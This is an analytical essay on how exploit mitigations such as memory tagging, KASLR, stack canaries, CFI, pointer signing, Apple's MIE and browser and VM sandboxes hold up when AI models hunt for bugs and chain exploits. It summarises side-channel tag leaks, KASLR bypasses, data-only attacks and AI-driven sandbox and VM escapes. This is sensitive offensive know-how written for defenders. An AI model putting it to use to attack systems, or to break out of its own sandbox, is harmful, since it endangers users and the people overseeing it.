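Memory tags are a much smaller secret. The Memory Tagging Extension in recent Arm processors attaches a 4-bit tag to every 16 bytes of memory. If the tags are random, a bad pointer's tag matches that of the memory it reaches one time in sixteen. *Optimized Memory Tagging on AmpereOne Processors* (2025) puts an attacker's chance at this 6% for use-after-free flaws and for overflows that land beyond the neighbouring block. Together these make up about half of the vulnerabilities in the survey it cites. By the formula above, the chance of at least one success is about 48% in ten tries and about 95% in 47.

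Four bits cannot withstand repeated guessing, so nearly all the protection comes from what happens after a failed guess. In the previous section's illustration, the attack ended for good once the defender noticed a failed try. Under that rule, an attacker with a one in sixteen chance per try eventually gets in about 87% of the time if the defender notices 1% of failures, 12% if the defender notices half of them, and 6% if the defender notices them all.

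*ARM MTE Performance in Practice (Extended Version)* (2026) argues that memory tagging would very likely make most memory exploits unreliable and detectable. It therefore calls it misleading to see tagging as a debugging aid and not a security feature, as many people do.

The odds also depend on how many targets the attacker has. Someone who tries once on each of 1,000 phones can expect to get into about 63 and crash a program on the other 937. That may satisfy a criminal who does not care whose phone it is. However, the manufacturer may then receive hundreds of crash reports about the same flaw. These would be unusually informative, because tagging stops a program close to the original mistake (Kim, Lee and colleagues, *TikTag*, 2024). An exploit that makes several bad accesses succeeds less often, getting through one time in 256 if it depends on two independent tags.

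### When the secret leaks

An attacker who can read the secret does not need to guess it. Kim and colleagues found a way to read memory tags on Google's Pixel 8 phone in less than four seconds, with a success rate above 95%.

They used a side channel, inferring the secret from the hardware's behaviour without reading it directly. Processors save time by running some instructions before it is clear that the program needs them, and discard the results if it doesn't. A tag mismatch in this discarded work does not crash the program, but it does affect which data the processor keeps in its fast memory, and the attacker can detect that by timing later accesses. The attacker can therefore test all sixteen tags without causing the crash that tagging depends on.

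Kim and colleagues demonstrated the leak against Chrome's JavaScript engine and the Linux kernel. In both cases the attacker can already run some code on the device. Someone sending requests to a remote server usually can't do that.

Arm acknowledged the problem in December 2023. Android's security team called it a hardware flaw in the Pixel 8, paid a bounty and decided to address it in Android's own defences. Chrome's team acknowledged the leak but did not fix it, because the engine's inner sandbox is not meant to keep memory contents or tags secret. Kim and colleagues partly agreed with that decision because Chrome did not use tagging by default at the time.

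Memory tagging can still stop some attacks after the tags leak. If neighbouring blocks always have different tags, an overflow from one into the next fails even when the attacker knows both tags. Leaks matter most where protection depends on chance, as with use-after-free flaws, and they are a concern for any system that relies on tagging all the time, such as Apple's Memory Integrity Enforcement.

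### The dispute over KASLR

The disagreement about KASLR is also about leaks, because its strength depends on how scarce they are. Carlini and colleagues call KASLR a hard barrier, although Mythos Preview got past it several times by finding another flaw. In one case the model didn't need a memory error, because the kernel deliberately reveals one of its addresses to ordinary programs.

On some phones, the attacker does not even have to search for the right address. Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, describes a case in *defeating kaslr by doing nothing at all* (2025). A researcher who could write anywhere in a Pixel phone's kernel memory, but had no leak to reveal its addresses, found that none was needed.

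The Linux kernel can reach all of the machine's physical memory through a second set of addresses, called the linear map. On 64-bit Arm devices this map always starts at the same address, and Pixel phones also load the kernel at the same physical address at every boot. Anyone who knows both addresses can calculate where the kernel's data is, even with KASLR switched on. The kernel's code cannot run from the linear map, so attackers who want to divert its execution still need the kernel's randomized addresses. But Project Zero notes that kernel attackers often want only to read and change data.

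Some other phones, such as the Samsung S25, do load the kernel at a random physical position, but the fixed map still helps attackers put their own data at an address they can predict. In a test on a Samsung S23, Project Zero restarted the phone 100 times, filled about 5 GB of memory each time and recorded which physical pages it received. Some pages were the same every time.

The Linux and Pixel teams told Project Zero that this was intended behaviour. The kernel has to leave room in the map for memory that might be added while the machine is running. Its developers could have kept the random placement too, but they decided not to do the engineering work. Project Zero calls the attitude behind such decisions "fatalistic".

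*EntryBleed* (Liu, Ravichandran and Yan, 2023) describes a hardware side channel that bypassed KASLR on Linux, even when the kernel kept its memory mappings separate from those of ordinary programs. However, neither Project Zero nor Google's threat analysts had seen anyone use a hardware side channel against KASLR in a real attack on Android, possibly because attackers had easier options.

The two views of KASLR lead to different priorities. If it is a hard barrier, every kernel address leak is a security bug, and randomising the linear map is worth the engineering effort. If it has already failed against local attackers, as the same researcher had written three years earlier, engineers should work on defences that still hold when the attacker knows every address. Neither view justifies switching KASLR off, and Project Zero wants both kinds of work.

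How far to rely on KASLR depends mainly on what access the attacker already has. If the attacker can already run code on the machine, through a malicious app or an account on a shared server, it is safest to assume KASLR offers no protection. A remote attacker generally needs a leak that works over the network, and Project Zero agrees that KASLR is still important in that case. Mythos Preview's failure to exploit the Linux kernel remotely is consistent with this, but Carlini and colleagues credit the kernel's layered defences as a whole, so it is unclear how much KASLR contributed.

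### The missing canary in FreeBSD

These odds apply only if the attacker has to guess the secret. Mythos Preview exploited a FreeBSD flaw, CVE-2026-4747, in code that checks requests to NFS, a system for sharing files over a network. There was no canary or random kernel address to guess. The canary was missing because the compiler option in use, -fstack-protector, adds canaries only to functions containing arrays of characters, and the vulnerable buffer was an array of integers.

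To reach the faulty code, an attacker still had to know one secret value, which had 2³² (about four billion) possibilities. Carlini and colleagues report that some servers gave anyone enough information to narrow these down to a few guesses.

FreeBSD (2026) announced the flaw on 26 March, said it affected every supported version, and credited "Nicholas Carlini using Claude". The advisory is unclear about whether an attacker must authenticate. It says a client can trigger the overflow without authenticating, but also that "an authenticated user" could take over the kernel. Carlini and colleagues say the attacker needs no account. Kernels that have not loaded the relevant module are not vulnerable.

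On 22 May the FreeBSD developer Mark Johnston repaired the canaries by changing the default to a stronger option, which gives a canary to every function that defines an array on the stack. He notes in *kernel: Enable -fstack-protector-strong by default* (2026) that this would have made the NFS flaw harder to exploit. He added the change to the stable branch of version 15 in June. According to a FreeBSD code review, the stronger option covers about 9,000 kernel functions, up from about 1,500. The kernel grew by about 1%, and benchmarks showed no consistent slowdown.

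Another FreeBSD flaw from 2026, CVE-2026-3038, was also a stack overflow in the kernel, but this one hit a canary. An ordinary user could therefore crash the machine but could not take it over with that flaw alone. FreeBSD warns that a second flaw might reveal the canary and make a takeover possible.

Randomisation can also have gaps in coverage. FreeBSD has randomised the addresses of ordinary programs by default on 64-bit machines since version 13.2, but its kernel stays at a fixed address. FreeBSD's *ASLR bypass for setuid executables via procctl(2)* (June 2026) describes how a local user could switch off randomisation for programs that run with higher privileges than the user has. The system was supposed to ignore the user's preference for these programs, but it discarded the preference only after it had chosen the address.

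Developers also have less reason to fix address leaks when a kernel doesn't randomize its addresses. The FreeBSD bug report *kcmp comparison results leak kernel object address ordering* (2026) describes a kernel feature that reveals the order of some objects in memory. On the security team's guidance, the reporter reclassified the report as informational because the kernel has no KASLR to defeat. That is reasonable today, but if FreeBSD adds KASLR later, its developers will have to find and close the leaks left unfixed.

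## Finding what control-flow and memory checks leave open

Canaries and random addresses protect a program only while a number stays secret. Other mitigations test every operation of a certain kind, such as each return from a function or each read from memory, and stop the program if the test fails. A forbidden operation fails every time, so repeated attempts alone should not defeat these mitigations. But each test covers only one property, and an attacker can look for a way to do damage without violating it.

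### What each check guarantees

W^X stops data from running as machine code, but it doesn't stop existing software from interpreting data as a program. Beer and Groß (2022), two Project Zero researchers, analyzed an iPhone spyware exploit that ran the attackers' own program this way, without adding any machine code. The exploit used an image decoder's operations as logic gates to build a small computer in memory, which it used only to make the phone load a set of stored expressions. Apple's own software evaluates such expressions, which Beer and Groß describe as "effectively Objective-C scripts" that can do almost anything an ordinary program can.

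CFI restricts jumps to stored addresses, and its strength depends on how narrowly it defines the allowed destinations. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions and a stored address that should only point to one of three sorting functions. Coarse CFI accepts the start of any function, so an attacker can choose from 10,000 destinations. Fine CFI typically accepts only functions that take the same types of input, which might leave 40. Even a perfect check would let the attacker swap one sorting function for another, and compilers generally can't work out a perfect check. CFI also protects only code compiled with it, and the agent in Heelan's hardest task bypassed CFI through a library that lacked it.

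A shadow stack is more exact, because each function call normally has one correct place to return to. It works only if the attacker can't change its second copy of the return addresses. Some software versions only hide that copy at a random address, which a leak can reveal, while recent processors can block ordinary writes to it. Both kinds protect only returns, so an attacker can still change other code addresses or plain data.

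Apple introduced pointer signing in its phone chips in 2018. The processor combines an address with a secret key and some context, such as the pointer's purpose, and stores a short signature in the pointer's spare bits. It checks the signature before the program uses the pointer, so an attacker who substitutes another address also needs a signature they can't compute. They may still be able to reuse a signed pointer from elsewhere if its key and context match, and signing doesn't protect pointers that developers left unsigned. Apple says timing differences in its original design could reveal a valid signature, and attacks of this kind cause no crash.

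On 4 November 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added a bypass of pointer signing to its catalogue of flaws that attackers have exploited. Apple had fixed the bypass in May 2024, two months after it was demonstrated at a hacking contest, according to RodHat's *CISA adds Apple CVE-2024-27834 to KEV* (2026). The official severity score is only 5.5 out of 10, because an attacker must already be able to read and write memory freely. RodHat objects that the score ignores the rest of the attack. Once pointer signing is bypassed, an earlier memory bug that seemed minor can lead to a takeover.

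Memory tagging checks reads and writes of data, not jumps. It is the only one of these checks that can stop an attacker from altering plain data, though not in every case.

### Data-only attacks

Suppose the sixteen-byte name from the first section's example belongs to a record whose next field stores whether the user is an administrator. An attacker sends 24 bytes, and the last eight overwrite that field and make the attacker an administrator. The attack doesn't run data as machine code, redirect a jump or return, or forge a signed pointer, so the checks for those don't catch it. Memory tagging doesn't catch it either, because the two fields are part of one allocation (a block of memory the program requested as a unit) and share its tag.

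| What the attacker does | Checks that can stop it |
|---|---|
| Runs machine code sent as data | W^X |
| Changes a return address | Shadow stack, and pointer signing if the program signs return addresses |
| Changes another stored code address | CFI, pointer signing |
| Changes data in a neighbouring allocation | Memory tagging |
| Changes data within the same allocation | None |
| Uses a mistake in the program's permission rules | None |

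Tagging can also protect code addresses, if the bad write crosses from one allocation into another.

Defenders can protect particular pieces of data. Apple's kernel, for example, keeps the records of each user's privileges in memory that its own code can't ordinarily write to, and it signs the pointers to many important objects. Such measures protect the most obvious targets, but defenders have to work out in advance which data an attacker would want to change, and a kernel holds a great deal of data that affects its behavior.

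### Apple's Memory Integrity Enforcement

Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE) is Apple's attempt to close most of these gaps at once. It is always on for the kernel and more than 70 other system processes on the iPhone 17 and iPhone Air, and Apple later brought it to Macs with the M5 chip. Other developers have to turn it on for their own apps.

Its first layer is the memory allocators, the software that assigns memory to a program's objects. An attacker with a use-after-free bug usually wants a different type of object to take the freed space, so that the program treats text, for example, as a pointer. Apple's allocators make this difficult by storing objects of different types in separate areas. They can separate objects only by whole pages of memory, which are 16 KB on iPhones, so they can't protect small objects of the same type from one another.

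Memory tagging covers those small objects. The system gives neighbouring allocations different tags and retags memory when reusing it, so an old pointer's tag no longer matches. Apple checks tags synchronously, so the processor blocks a bad access before it takes effect. Apple rejected the asynchronous mode in Arm's original design, which reports the error slightly later, because an attacker could use the delay.

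Apple also worked with Arm to fix a gap in the original specification, under which the hardware did not check accesses to untagged memory, such as a program's global variables. An attacker could therefore use an overflow in tagged memory to change those variables directly. The revised specification requires an access from tagged to untagged memory to carry the tag of the region it starts from.

The remaining part of MIE keeps the tags secret. A separate monitor protects the stored tags even from an attacker who has taken over the kernel. The system frequently reseeds the random number generator that picks new tags. Apple also designed its chips so that a tag's value doesn't affect work the processor does in advance and may discard. The Pixel 8 leak came from such an effect.

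A related leak, Spectre variant 1, was harder to address because the general fixes slow the processor too much. Apple instead limited what each vulnerable stretch of code can reveal. It estimates that attackers would typically need 25 or more such stretches for an exploit to succeed more than 95% of the time, unless one of them is related to the bug in use. If each stretch contributed the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 11%. Attackers can search for these stretches offline, so this part of the design looks more like friction than the tag checks do.

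Apple's own attackers worked on MIE from 2020 to 2025. They tried to rebuild six real exploit chains to work against it and failed, even when they swapped in new bugs. Since real attackers would adapt, the team also took the recent vulnerabilities that seemed most likely to survive, listed every way they could think of to exploit them, and found the few remaining effects too unreliable to build on. Apple concedes that overflows within a single allocation get past MIE, but calls them extremely rare.

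This is good evidence that MIE breaks existing exploits and forces attackers to start again with different bugs, but weaker evidence about how long that would take, because the evidence depends on what one company's experts could think of.

### Calif's exploit on an M5 Mac

In May 2026, eight months after Apple announced MIE, the security company Calif reported the first public kernel exploit to work on a physical M5 machine with MIE active in the kernel. The machine was running macOS 26.4.1. The data-only attack started from an ordinary user account and ended with root access, which is full administrative control. Bruce Dang found the two bugs on 25 April, Dion Blazakis joined the company two days later, Josh Maine built the tools, and they had a working exploit by 1 May.

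Mythos Preview helped find the bugs and assisted throughout the work. Calif says the model found them quickly because they belonged to known classes, but that getting past a new mitigation without human help was "tricky", and that the team's expertise mattered there. The company had set out partly to see what experts and a strong model could do together, so the work did not test the model alone.

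*Apple MIE Exploitation Challenge* (Blazakis, Dang and Maine, 2026) describes two bugs in code that connects a Mac to file servers. Apple fixed both in macOS 26.6 on 27 July, the day the description was published. One was a type confusion, in which the kernel treats one kind of object as another. The other leaked kernel memory that the system had not cleared. Apple's account of MIE concentrates on overflows and use-after-free bugs, and neither bug is of those kinds. This fits the idea that attackers move to whatever a check does not cover, although we can't tell from the bug classes alone how the exploit dealt with each of Apple's defences.

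The team planned to present the whole exploit at the Black Hat conference on 5 August and then publish a 55-page report. In mid-November, Calif's list of its Apple research still did not include the report.

### The public challenge and Kimi K3

Blazakis and colleagues also invited people and AI agents to build their own exploit from the same two bugs, on a modern Mac with all of MIE enabled. The security researcher Matt Suiche gave the task to an agent running on Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. In *Calif MIE, Part I* (Suiche, 2026), the agent gives its own account of the attempt. Suiche left the technical choices to the agent but commented on its progress, for example telling it when it had reached a dead end.

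After five days, the agent had not gained root access. It had been active for about 43 hours and had used an estimated 8.8 million tokens, less than a fifth as many as the successful agent used in Heelan's hardest task. It could make limited writes to kernel memory and read small amounts of it, and it had worked out the kernel's random position on nine separate boots. The protected privilege records and signed pointers described above had blocked two direct routes to root.

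The agent got stuck because it had to find the address of some of its own data again after every restart, and the information leak usually revealed nothing useful. It attributed this to the virtual machine Suiche had it attack, which does so little that its memory holds few leftovers to leak. The agent predicted that the leak would reveal the address on a busy physical Mac and that the rest of the work needed no new insight. Both predictions are untested.

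The experiment also shows less about MIE than its title suggests. The account lists KASLR, pointer signing and protected memory among the defences in place, but not memory tagging, so the agent may never have had to deal with tags. The experiment does show that a freely available model can make substantial progress in exploiting a modern kernel from a description of two bugs. According to the agent, models from Anthropic or OpenAI would have refused to continue as soon as they saw a crash log. Suiche had promised a second part comparing the agent's reasoning with Calif's solution, but had not posted it by 10 September.

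### Did five years of engineering fall in a week?

The dates support that description, but they leave out most of the preparation. Calif's week began when Dang found the bugs, but the company had already been looking for ways to build exploits that survive memory tagging. Between March and late July, it reported 38 vulnerabilities to Apple. The exploit also did less than the spyware that Apple designed MIE to stop. Calif started with an account on a Mac, while spyware has to get into a phone from outside, often through a message, and may have to get past several protected programs before it reaches the kernel.

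I would slightly discount each of the reasons for reassurance, which are that the attack took rare bugs, rare experts and local access.

The need for local access is the most solid of the three, but it helps only while attackers have no other way in. In August, Calif announced two exploits that each gave remote root access to macOS without a login, and said they had taken four hours.

The bugs were less rare than they might seem. Apple's *About the security content of macOS Tahoe 26.6* credits the type confusion to four parties besides Calif, and the memory leak to Dang alone. It describes the impact of the type confusion only as an app being able to crash the system. Blazakis and colleagues call the pair "especially, though not uniquely, powerful". The supply of candidates is also growing. Zero Day Initiative's *The July 2026 Apple Security Update Review* (2026) counts 210 distinct flaws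 that Apple fixed in July, up from 37 the month before. Most of those would be no use against MIE, but an attacker needs only a couple of useful ones.

The remaining barrier is human expertise. Heelan's agents got past W^X, CFI and a shadow stack by themselves for at most about $150, whereas Calif still needed people who understood Apple's kernel. Getting past MIE therefore took expertise that the best model available in April did not reliably supply. But expertise is a weaker barrier than a secret or the absence of a bug, because a better model may supply it, and stronger models have come out since. A defender can reasonably count on MIE to make many memory bugs useless and to break existing exploits, but it would be unwise to count on it to keep a determined local user out of the kernel for years.

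### Flaws that corrupt no memory

Some attacks do nothing that control-flow or memory checks are designed to detect. *Who needs permissions and the orange dot that never lit* (Tsytsarkin, 2026) describes a flaw that let an iPhone or Mac app record from the microphone after the user had refused permission. Apple's audio software decided whether to allow a recording partly from an identity that the app supplied, and the app could pass itself off as the audio software. On one version of the system, the orange recording indicator also stayed off. Apple fixed the flaw in August 2026.

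The mistake was in a rule about whom to trust, so perfect memory checks would have made no difference. The same is true of a login flaw listed in Apple's *About the security content of macOS Tahoe 26.6.1* (2026) that let somebody on the network into Screen Sharing, the Mac's remote-control feature, without valid credentials. An agent can search for mistakes like these as persistently as for memory bugs, and anyone who finds one doesn't need to get past MIE.

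## Counting the further bugs a sandbox demands

An attacker who gets past every check inside a program controls that program, and a sandbox limits what they can do with it. The sandbox can force the attacker to find another vulnerability before doing anything useful, and it can put code out of the attacker's reach, so that the bugs in it no longer matter. AI agents make further vulnerabilities easier to find, but they don't help an attacker who can't reach the faulty code.

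### How a browser contains a web page

Chrome runs its riskiest work, such as laying out pages, running scripts and decoding video, in separate sandboxed processes, while one central process runs without a sandbox. Theori's *Cleanly Escaping the Chrome Sandbox* explains that Chrome also keeps data from different websites in different processes, so an attacker who takes over one site's process should not be able to read the user's data from another site. Most Chrome exploits therefore need at least two bugs, one to take over a page's process and one to escape its sandbox.

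An attacker can escape the sandbox through the central process, which exchanges messages with the sandboxed ones, or directly through the operating system's kernel. In *Linux Kernel CVE 2017 5123*, salls describes two layers of protection in Chrome on Linux. One removes the process's access to files and other resources. The other, a system-call filter, blocks requests to the kernel that a web page's process should not need. But the filter allowed the request needed to trigger the kernel bug that salls exploited, so an attacker could trigger it from inside the sandbox.

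Filters also let through more than their designers intend. A request that a page needs may accept options that switch on obscure features, and Google Project Zero's *From Chrome renderer code exec to kernel* (2025) notes that these often seem buggier than the main feature. The exploit it describes gained control of kernel memory from inside Chrome's sandbox through an option for sending urgent data between programs on the same machine. Chrome did not use the option and has since blocked it. Mythos Preview's $2,000 Linux exploit also started from a bug in this feature. Unlike fixing a single bug, blocking the option also protects Chrome's users from the bugs in it that nobody has found.

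Restricting user namespaces works in a similar way. A user namespace is a private view of a Linux system in which an ordinary user counts as an administrator. These powers apply only inside the namespace, but they give access to parts of the kernel that ordinary users can't otherwise reach, including the network-administration code that both Linux exploits published by Carlini and colleagues depend on. Browsers use namespaces to build their sandboxes, so allowing namespaces only for chosen programs is usually better than switching them off.

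### A sandbox around the JavaScript engine

According to the V8 developers, every Chrome exploit caught in real attacks from 2021 to 2023 began with memory corruption in a page's process, and 60% of those flaws were in V8. Most V8 bugs are logic errors. For example, V8's compiler may leave out a bounds check because it fails to account for an array shrinking, so the machine code it produces writes past the end of the array. Rewriting the compiler in a memory-safe language would not prevent this, because the faulty code is the compiler's output.

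The developers decided to contain the damage instead. The V8 heap sandbox keeps JavaScript objects in a one-terabyte region and replaces the pointers stored there with 40-bit offsets from the region's start. Since 2⁴⁰ bytes is one terabyte, an attacker who changes an offset still gets an address inside the region. For data outside the region, an object holds only an index into a protected table of addresses. The sandbox slows typical workloads by about 1% or less.

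A typical Chrome attack then needs three bugs, according to saelo (2024) in *The V8 Heap Sandbox*: one in V8, one in the heap sandbox and one in the process sandbox. However, the heap sandbox is meant to prevent only writes outside the region, and Chromium's *V8 Sandbox* says that reads do not strictly count as violations. The V8 developers found that nearly all the escapes discovered early on were simple errors, such as missing bounds checks, and hoped this would make the new boundary easier to defend than V8. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber found two previously unknown bugs that together allowed an escape from the heap sandbox, though an attacker would still have had to escape the process sandbox.

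### Containers and virtual machines

A container gives a program its own files and its own view of the system, but every container on a machine shares the host's kernel. A single kernel exploit can therefore be enough to escape any of them. Someone running code in a container starts from much the same position as a local user, and Mythos Preview repeatedly took over Linux from that position. A strict system-call filter makes a container a better barrier because code inside it can reach less of the kernel.

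A virtual machine runs its own kernel on simulated hardware. An attacker who takes over that kernel still has to get through the virtual machine monitor, which simulates the hardware, or through the host kernel code that supports the monitor. That code is usually far smaller than a whole kernel.

The two published results from AI models differ. Mythos Preview could not build a working exploit for the flaw it found in a memory-safe monitor, although Carlini and colleagues say the flaw would make it easy to crash the host. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5.6-Cyber escaped a virtual machine three times. The machine ran on QEMU and KVM, the usual Linux virtualization software, on an engineer's own computer. The model first used recently published bugs in the host's kernel. After the engineer installed every available update, it used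 published bugs whose fixes had not reached the Linux distribution, or which nobody had classified as security bugs. The engineer then rebuilt QEMU from the latest source code, and the model found several new bugs.

The second test used a later model and a different monitor, so it is hard to say which change made the difference. But the result is enough to show that we can't assume a virtual machine is a hard barrier without knowing what software it runs on. Two of the three escapes did not need an unknown bug.

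Restricted namespaces, filters and virtual machines put kernel code out of reach, while the rest mostly just demand another bug:

| Sandbox | Where the attacker needs a further bug | Code it puts out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Separate browser processes | Central process or kernel | None by itself |
| System-call filter | Kernel code the filter still allows | Kernel code behind the refused requests |
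| Restricted user namespaces | Kernel code open to ordinary users | Kernel code reserved for administrators |
| V8 heap sandbox | The boundary of the heap sandbox | None |
| Container | The shared kernel | None, unless it has a filter |
| Virtual machine | The monitor, or the host kernel's support for it | Most of the host's kernel |

### The arithmetic of a chain

Suppose an attack has to get through three layers, and the attacker has a usable bug in the first with a chance of 0.5, in the second with a chance of 0.2 and in the third with a chance of 0.1. If the layers are independent, the chance of having a complete chain is

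0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.01

or 1%. Real layers often share code, which makes the attacker's position better than this. If the second and third layers both rely on the same kernel, for example, a bug that opens the third may always open the second as well. The attacker then needs only two bugs, and the chance rises to 0.5 × 0.1, or 5%.

When bugs become easier to find, every factor rises at once. If all three double, they become 1, 0.4 and 0.2, and the chance of a full chain goes from 1% to 8%. Defenders who count on many weak layers are therefore more exposed to a general improvement in bug-finding than the original 1% suggests. Removing an interface that is the only way through a layer reduces that layer's factor to zero, and therefore the product too, however good attackers are at finding bugs. More often a layer has several ways through, and removing one only lowers its factor.

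Each factor depends on how many bugs the attacker can reach. If a layer has *n* usable bugs and the attacker finds each of them with chance *q*, the earlier formula for repeated guesses gives the chance of finding at least one:

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If a sandbox has ten bugs that would each let an attacker escape, and the attacker has a 1% chance of finding each one, the chance of escape is about 10%. If AI makes the attacker ten times as likely to find each bug, the chance rises to 65%. But if defenders have already fixed nine of the ten, it falls back to 10%. The value of requiring attackers to find one more bug therefore depends mainly on how many are left.

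### What the models have chained together

Mythos Preview exploited Linux from a local account but not remotely, which shows how much the starting point matters. Each local exploit needed two to four vulnerabilities because a single kernel bug often allows only one forbidden action, such as reading memory or writing to it. In one case Carlini and colleagues describe, the model used one bug to bypass KASLR, a second to read an important record, and a third to write to memory the kernel had already freed.

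These chains combine separate bugs in a single layer, the kernel. A local user can reach a lot of kernel code, while a remote attacker can reach less of it and usually can't read the kernel's memory to plan the next step.

Browsers are harder to defend because a web page runs the attacker's own code on the victim's machine. Mythos Preview wrote one browser exploit that used four vulnerabilities to escape both the page's sandbox and the operating system's. Carlini and colleagues also describe a web page that let an attacker write directly to the kernel of any visitor's computer. The model found the browser bugs and built the first stage of that exploit on its own, then worked with people to add a sandbox escape and a kernel exploit. Carlini and colleagues withheld the details because the bugs had not yet been fixed.

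Other models have usually fallen short of a full chain or faced an easier test. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol found bugs and parts of exploits in Chromium and Firefox but did not produce a complete chain on its own. GPT-6 Astra did write an exploit for an unknown flaw in a common browser's JavaScript engine, but Irregular had switched off the sandbox around web content and notes that a complete attack would also need a sandbox escape. For the best models, the chance of finding the first bug in a browser chain is probably now close to one. Sandboxes still matter because the chances of completing the later steps are lower.

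### Hardening Firefox

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has published the fullest account of a defender searching its own sandbox with AI. Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) reported in March that Claude Opus 4.6, the first model used in this work, had found 22 security flaws, 14 of them high-severity. The following month, Firefox 150 included fixes for 271 bugs found by Mythos Preview. Mozilla rated 180 of these high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low.

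Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports 423 security fixes for April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. More than 100 people contributed code. The agents had to produce a test that triggered each suspected bug, which kept false reports rare. Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead counted fewer than 15 false reports, according to Help Net Security's *What Mozilla learned running an AI security bug hunting pipeline on Firefox*.

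To look for sandbox escapes, Mozilla let the agents assume that an earlier bug had given them control of a page's process. They could rewrite Firefox's source code as long as the altered code ran only inside the sandbox. This tests the sandbox, the second layer of defense, without waiting for someone to find a way through the first. Fuzzing, an older method that feeds a program huge numbers of random inputs, had found few bugs of this kind.

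Mozilla published a sample of twelve bug reports. Four describe ways for a compromised page to attack the main process, although one of these would also need an undiscovered flaw in an image decoder. A fifth describes an escape from RLBox, a smaller sandbox that Firefox puts around third-party code. The bug was in the code that checks values leaving the sandbox. RLBox and the process sandbox both depend on such checks because the code inside them has to exchange data with code outside.

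The agents also failed at many escapes because of a change Mozilla had already made. JavaScript objects inherit behaviour from shared templates called prototypes, so an attacker who alters a prototype can change how many other objects behave. Researchers had earlier sent Mozilla several sandbox escapes that altered prototypes in the main process. Instead of fixing these one at a time, Mozilla froze the prototypes by default. When its engineers read the agents' logs in 2026, they found many attempts at the same kind of escape, and the freeze had blocked all of them.

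Mozilla does not say how many of these attempts there were, and the agents did find other ways out. Still, this is good evidence for removing a route instead of fixing each bug along it. The change protected Firefox against attackers that did not exist when Mozilla made it, even though nobody knew which bugs they would try.

The count of 180 high-severity bugs doesn't measure the number of ways to take over a computer, because Mozilla assigns this rating by the type of crash and seldom checks whether an exploit is possible. Mozilla also says that a single bug, however severe, is usually not enough to compromise Firefox.

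### Will the bugs run out?

Browser makers used to assume that they could never find all the bugs. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* describes the old aim as making exploits so expensive that only attackers with practically unlimited budgets could afford them, and even they would hesitate to waste them. Mozilla now considers the number of bugs finite and expects defenders to become able to find them all, because it says Mythos Preview could find every category of bug that people can and had found none that an elite researcher could not have found. It does not expect later models to discover bugs beyond human comprehension, because people designed Firefox in separate parts so that they could understand it. Mozilla warns that this could change if AI writes code too complicated for people to follow.

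Timothée Chauvin makes a more general version of the argument in *Vulnerabilities and exploits*. He says that until recently, attackers and defenders each examined a small part of a huge amount of code. They seldom found the same bugs, so almost everything an attacker found was still usable. AI lets defenders search nearly all of the code, and in the limit they find every bug and leave none for attackers.

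The limit may be a long way off, and the path to it is not steadily downhill. Suppose a program has 1,000 bugs, and attackers and defenders each find the same share of them independently:

| Share each side finds | Bugs attackers find | Of these, unknown to defenders |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | about 48 |
| 50% | 500 | 250 |
| 80% | 800 | 160 |
| 95% | 950 | about 48 |
| 99% | 990 | about 10 |

When both sides go from finding 5% of the bugs to finding 80%, attackers have more than three times as many usable bugs as before. Defenders are better off than at the start only when they find more than 95%.

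So Chauvin's conclusion depends on attackers and defenders finding the same bugs, or on defenders being far ahead. He thinks the two sides would probably find many of the same bugs if they used the same model on the same code. The two Mac bugs from the previous section are a mixed example, since Apple credited four other parties with one of them and nobody else with the other. Attackers can also choose to search where defenders haven't. Chauvin notes that they already did this with fuzzing, concentrating on code that public reports showed nobody was fuzzing.

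Chauvin estimates that Mythos Preview, together with earlier models and methods, found 70% to 80% of the severe vulnerabilities in the code it reviewed. He bases this on his view that most severe bugs are easy to spot for anyone reading the right code and looking for them. Mythos Preview found so many partly because nobody had searched most of those projects with AI. If he is right, no later model will find as many old bugs as Mythos Preview did.

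One objection is that each new model will find more elaborate bugs that the last one missed. Chauvin calls both positions reasonable and presents his figure as a best guess. He also names exceptions to the rule that severe bugs are simple, mainly use-after-free flaws, weaknesses in cryptographic protocols and race conditions, in which the outcome depends on the exact timing of events. These exceptions matter for sandboxes, since two of the Firefox escapes that Mozilla published combine a race condition with a use-after-free.

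Firefox now offers a rough check of Chauvin's estimate. If the 180 high-severity bugs fixed in version 150 were 70% to 80% of the total, between 45 and 77 remained. In November, OpenAI said its new GPT-6 Cyber had found 81 more that Mozilla rated high, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) report in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that Mozilla was meanwhile still using AI models to find and fix security bugs, and had moved to a faster release schedule. The comparison is loose, because the 180 leave out severe bugs found by other means and some of the 81 may be in newer code. Still, it suggests that Chauvin's estimate was somewhat too high for Firefox. His prediction that no later model would find as many bugs as Mythos Preview has held there so far.

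The number of bugs attackers can use may not fall even when the total number does. OpenAI also said that GPT-6 Cyber had reproduced 1,724 Linux vulnerabilities and written working exploits for 948 of them, or 55%. GPT-5.6 Sol had written working exploits for 166 with the same tools. If a better model can exploit five times as many of the same bugs, defenders have to remove four-fifths of them just to keep the number of usable bugs from rising.

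Counts of published flaws are a poor way to track this. Arghire's *Chrome, Firefox Updates Patch Over 100 Vulnerabilities* (30 September 2026) reported another large batch of fixes, including some for flaws that could let an attacker escape the sandbox. A large batch may mean that many bugs remain or that defenders are fixing them quickly. Braun and Kerschbaumer note that Mozilla used to group the memory bugs it found internally under one identifier and now lists each separately, which raises the count even if the software has not changed.

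Defenders would learn more from the overlap between separate searches. If one search finds 100 bugs, another finds 80, and 40 of them are the same, the second search has found 40% of the first search's bugs. If the searches are independent, the second has probably found about 40% of all the bugs, which puts the total near 200 and leaves about 60 that neither found. Two searches with similar models would share more bugs than chance predicts, so the true total would be higher than this estimate.

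## Removing whole classes of bugs

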